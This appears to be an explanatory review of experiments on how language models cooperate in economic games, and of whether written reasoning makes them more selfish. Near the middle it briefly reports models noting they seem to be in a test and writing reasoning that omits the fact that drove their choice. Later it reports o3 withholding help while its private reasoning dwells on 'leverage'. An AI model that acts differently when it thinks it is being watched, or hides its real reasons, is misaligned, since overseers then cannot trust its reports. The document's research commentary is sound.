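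Trust also depends on what a person chooses to ignore. Hoffman and colleagues remark that voters want politicians to weigh the likely deaths before a war, but not their own chances of re-election. Ignoring what one stands to lose should win trust, but people can just as easily avoid learning what their choices do to others. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, participants could click a button to see how much another person would receive. Some didn't click, and took the option that paid them the most. They may have wanted an excuse to be selfish, although some perhaps just wanted to avoid a click or get their money sooner.

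## Experiments with language models that do and do not reason first

Experimenters can tell people to answer quickly but can't stop them from thinking, and many people miss the time limit. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem easier to control. An experimenter can ask a model to answer immediately or to write out its reasoning in steps first, called a chain of thought. Since late 2024, companies have also offered "reasoning models", which they train to produce such steps before every answer.

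### One game, with and without written reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the four-player public goods game from the 2012 study of human players. In each run, the model played one round and had to either contribute all 100 of its points or keep them. In 100 runs without written reasoning, it contributed 96 times. Its contribution rate fell steeply when it wrote five or six steps of reasoning first, and was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and choose again also cut contributions by more than half.

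Four players who each contribute 96% of the time end with an average combined total of 784 points, compared with 532 for four who each contribute 33% of the time.

GPT-4o also wrote the list of steps, and in one run the fifth and last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the rules of the game did not include an instruction to maximise its own points. Part of the drop may therefore come from a selfish goal that the model added to its steps, much as an instruction to use the brain may have led people to look after themselves.

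Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from four companies. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 (OpenAI) | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / the same with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

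Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair. But only the last row compares the same model with reasoning off and on, and there the drop was four to six points. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so which company made a model mattered at least as much as whether it reasoned.

The reasoning models also gave away less in a dictator game. Three further games measured punishment. In one, the model saw player B take 30 points from player C, who lost 50, and could give up 6 points to remove 30 from B. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 runs and o1 in 59. Each act of punishment removes 36 points from the group, and in a one-shot game it can't improve anyone's later behaviour, so o1 did better by joint payoff. Li and Shirado instead treat punishment as a contribution to upholding norms. Reasoning models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, however, punished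 more than their non-reasoning counterparts in two of the three games.

In the last experiment, groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game, with zero to four o1 players and GPT-4o in the remaining places. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures seem to exclude starting points. If everyone contributed in every round, the forty contributions would add exactly 4,000 points, and 740 fits a contribution rate of just under 20%, close to the o1 groups' actual rate. With starting points included, the totals would be 7,932 and 4,740.

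In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on it, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. In groups with two players of each model, the share of players who contributed fell from 57.5% at first to less than half by the end, because GPT-4o cut its contributions by more than o1 raised its own.

This was not a fair test of strategic cooperation, because a player who reasons about future rewards needs some idea of how likely they are. Li and Shirado deliberately did not announce that the game would repeat, partly because the models might have read that cooperation is advantageous in repeated games. After each round, the models learned that they would play again with the same group, but never how long the game would continue.

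### Groups that can punish and reward

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied longer games in which players could enforce cooperation. Seven agents, each run by a language model, played 15 rounds. In every round, each agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two institutions, only one of which allowed sanctions, and chose how much to contribute to that institution's pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the institution's members shared it equally. Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

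An agent ends a round with 40 tokens if nobody contributes and 52 if everybody contributes everything. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each unit of punishment destroys four tokens. Without punishment, average earnings would therefore be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. The last column below uses this formula to estimate how much each agent lost per round because of punishment.

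| Model | Contributed | Free riders | Earned per round | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
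| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The first four are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish four patterns over time. All the ordinary models became more cooperative or stayed highly cooperative, and most of them settled almost entirely in the sanctioning institution. The contributions of o1-mini collapsed towards zero. The o3-mini model kept giving about half its tokens at low and medium reasoning effort, whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing and free riding.

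The ordinary models contributed more than the reasoning models, but they didn't always earn more. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned less than three of the five reasoning entries did, because its agents punished one another so much. One reasoning entry, o3-mini at medium effort, had no free riders.

The three o3-mini rows show one model at different levels of reasoning effort, which is the closest this study comes to switching reasoning on and off. More reasoning went with higher contributions and lower earnings. The evidence is weak because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of o3-mini at high effort and one of o1-preview, compared with five for the others. Still, it suggests that reasoning can hurt a group by making its members harsher as well as by making them stingier.

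Every agent also had to justify its choices in writing, so even the ordinary models produced reasons. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of model more than it compares reasoning with no reasoning. Agents in cooperative groups mostly wrote about the benefit to everyone, while agents in groups where cooperation collapsed mentioned equilibrium strategies much more often.

### What the comparison can show

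The models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o, so the two differ in much more than the time they take to answer. Li and Shirado suggest that ordinary models learned to be generous from training in which people rated their answers, while the techniques behind reasoning models come partly from work on beating experts at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They did not test this explanation.

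A model was probably trained on thousands of descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, most of which explain that a rational player defects, so a chain of thought that ends in defection may be a calculation or a remembered textbook passage. Some models write that they seem to be in a test. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that this happens at a noticeable rate, and that written reasoning does not always mention the fact that changed the choice.

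The instructions also matter. Neither 2025 study gave the models a goal, so each model had to supply its own. Most people who play for money have a use for the money, but points are worth nothing to a language model unless the prompt or its training makes them matter. Experimenters in later studies often set a goal, so those results partly reflect how well a model pursues it.

An answer without written reasoning is also not an intuition in the psychological sense. In the social heuristics hypothesis, intuition comes from a person's own dealings with others, and GPT-4o has had none. Its 96% result reflects human writing and the preferences of the people who rated its answers, so it is not evidence about where human generosity comes from. The 100 runs are not comparable to 100 people either, because they show how reliably one model responds to one prompt. A small p-value does not indicate how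 the model would respond to a different wording.

The experiments are better evidence about language models themselves. They show that writing out the payoffs of a one-shot dilemma can change the same model's answer from cooperative to selfish, as happened with GPT-4o. Finding out whether this usually happens would require testing more models.

### Tests on newer models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. Two of the models played the same games with reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate from 39.8% to 39.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5% to 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than the ordinary V3 (36.6% versus 31.0%), whereas Li and Shirado had found the reverse in one-shot games.

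Those differences are much smaller than those between companies and versions, where cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that a model's maker predicts cooperation better than its reasoning ability does. The full range is hard to interpret because the larger models played only against fixed programs such as tit for tat, while the smaller ones also played each other, and a model that returns cooperation will look less cooperative against uncooperative opponents. Affonso also lists the Gemini 3 models as non-reasoning, whereas another 2026 study counts Gemini 3 as a reasoning model. Comparing the same model with reasoning switched off and on avoids both problems.

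In one-shot games, the earlier difference between models that reason first and models that don't has mostly disappeared. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including a small traveller's dilemma, and all the modern models defected throughout, with or without reasoning. The instructions gave them selfish goals, so defecting was the correct answer.

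The same models cooperated much more when the researchers changed the rules so that cooperation could pay. Four kinds of change helped:

- playing repeatedly with the same partner;
- seeing how a new partner had treated others;
- handing the decision to a mediator whose plan was public;
- signing contracts for payments that depended on what each player did.

Contracts and mediators worked best for producing cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma the models played, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the partner gets nothing. If both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the partner 1.5, defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also earns 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting. A selfish player who reasons well will therefore see that cooperating is better whatever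 the partner does. Most of the models' written justifications appealed to self-interest. Repeated play was less dependable, and cooperation fell sharply when partners kept changing.

Reasoning can even favour cooperation in a single round, if the partner is enough like the player. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), almost all the models defected in an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the experimenters gave a score for how similar the partner was, six of the nine models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with the switch somewhere between 60 and 80%. One way to make sense of this is to treat the score as the probability *s* that both players choose the same thing. Cooperating then earns *sb* − *c* on average and defecting earns (1 − *s*)*b*, so cooperating is better when

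*s* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*b*).

With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the partner makes the same choice is above 62.5%. With a benefit of 2, the threshold is 75%. More reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to the theory. Not everyone would accept this argument for cooperating, since a player's choice doesn't cause the partner's, and someone who takes the partner's move as settled still gains *c* by defecting.

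Long games give the most mixed results. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven freely available models play four games for up to 500 rounds. Each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and the models were told to maximise long-term rewards. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models were shown more of the past, even though these conditions should make it easy to sustain. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when shown the last two rounds, and in 21% when shown the last 80.

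Removing the written reasoning usually reduced the decline. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned and in all of them when it didn't. However, Liu and colleagues selected the game with the largest gap for each model, and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost perfectly in the other three games while reasoning. In other cases, reasoning increased cooperation. In the traveller's dilemma with five rounds visible, for example, Llama-4-Scout made the highest claim about 98% of the time with reasoning and almost never without it.

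The content of the models' reasoning seems to matter more than whether they reason at all. They wrote more about future rounds when cooperation lasted and more about past rounds when it broke down. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning about the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, which the examples didn't cover. But 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate and to justify it. *SODE* (2026) found a similar effect without training, when presenting a game as a long-term relationship made a reasoning model cooperate more and delayed its first defection.

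Some reasoning models fail to cooperate even where there is no dilemma. In the experiments in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lost nothing by helping each other, yet OpenAI's o3 often withheld help, and words like "leverage" appeared often in its private reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini rarely withheld help, but its groups also did poorly because it made too many mistakes.

Newer models do better on a similar test. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a game in which cooperating is best for both players whatever the other does. Three older models without reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were matching a partner who had defected. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated. They still did better than the older models when the researchers reduced their reasoning,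 so some of the improvement probably comes from training. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every choice, but did not ask the older models to do so in their main runs.

In 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the three newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one. They differed most in the last round. In that round, Claude 4.6 always cooperated with a generous partner and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. Defecting against a partner who cooperates earns 7 points instead of 5 but leaves the partner with 2 instead of 5, so the pair's total for the round falls from 10 to 9.
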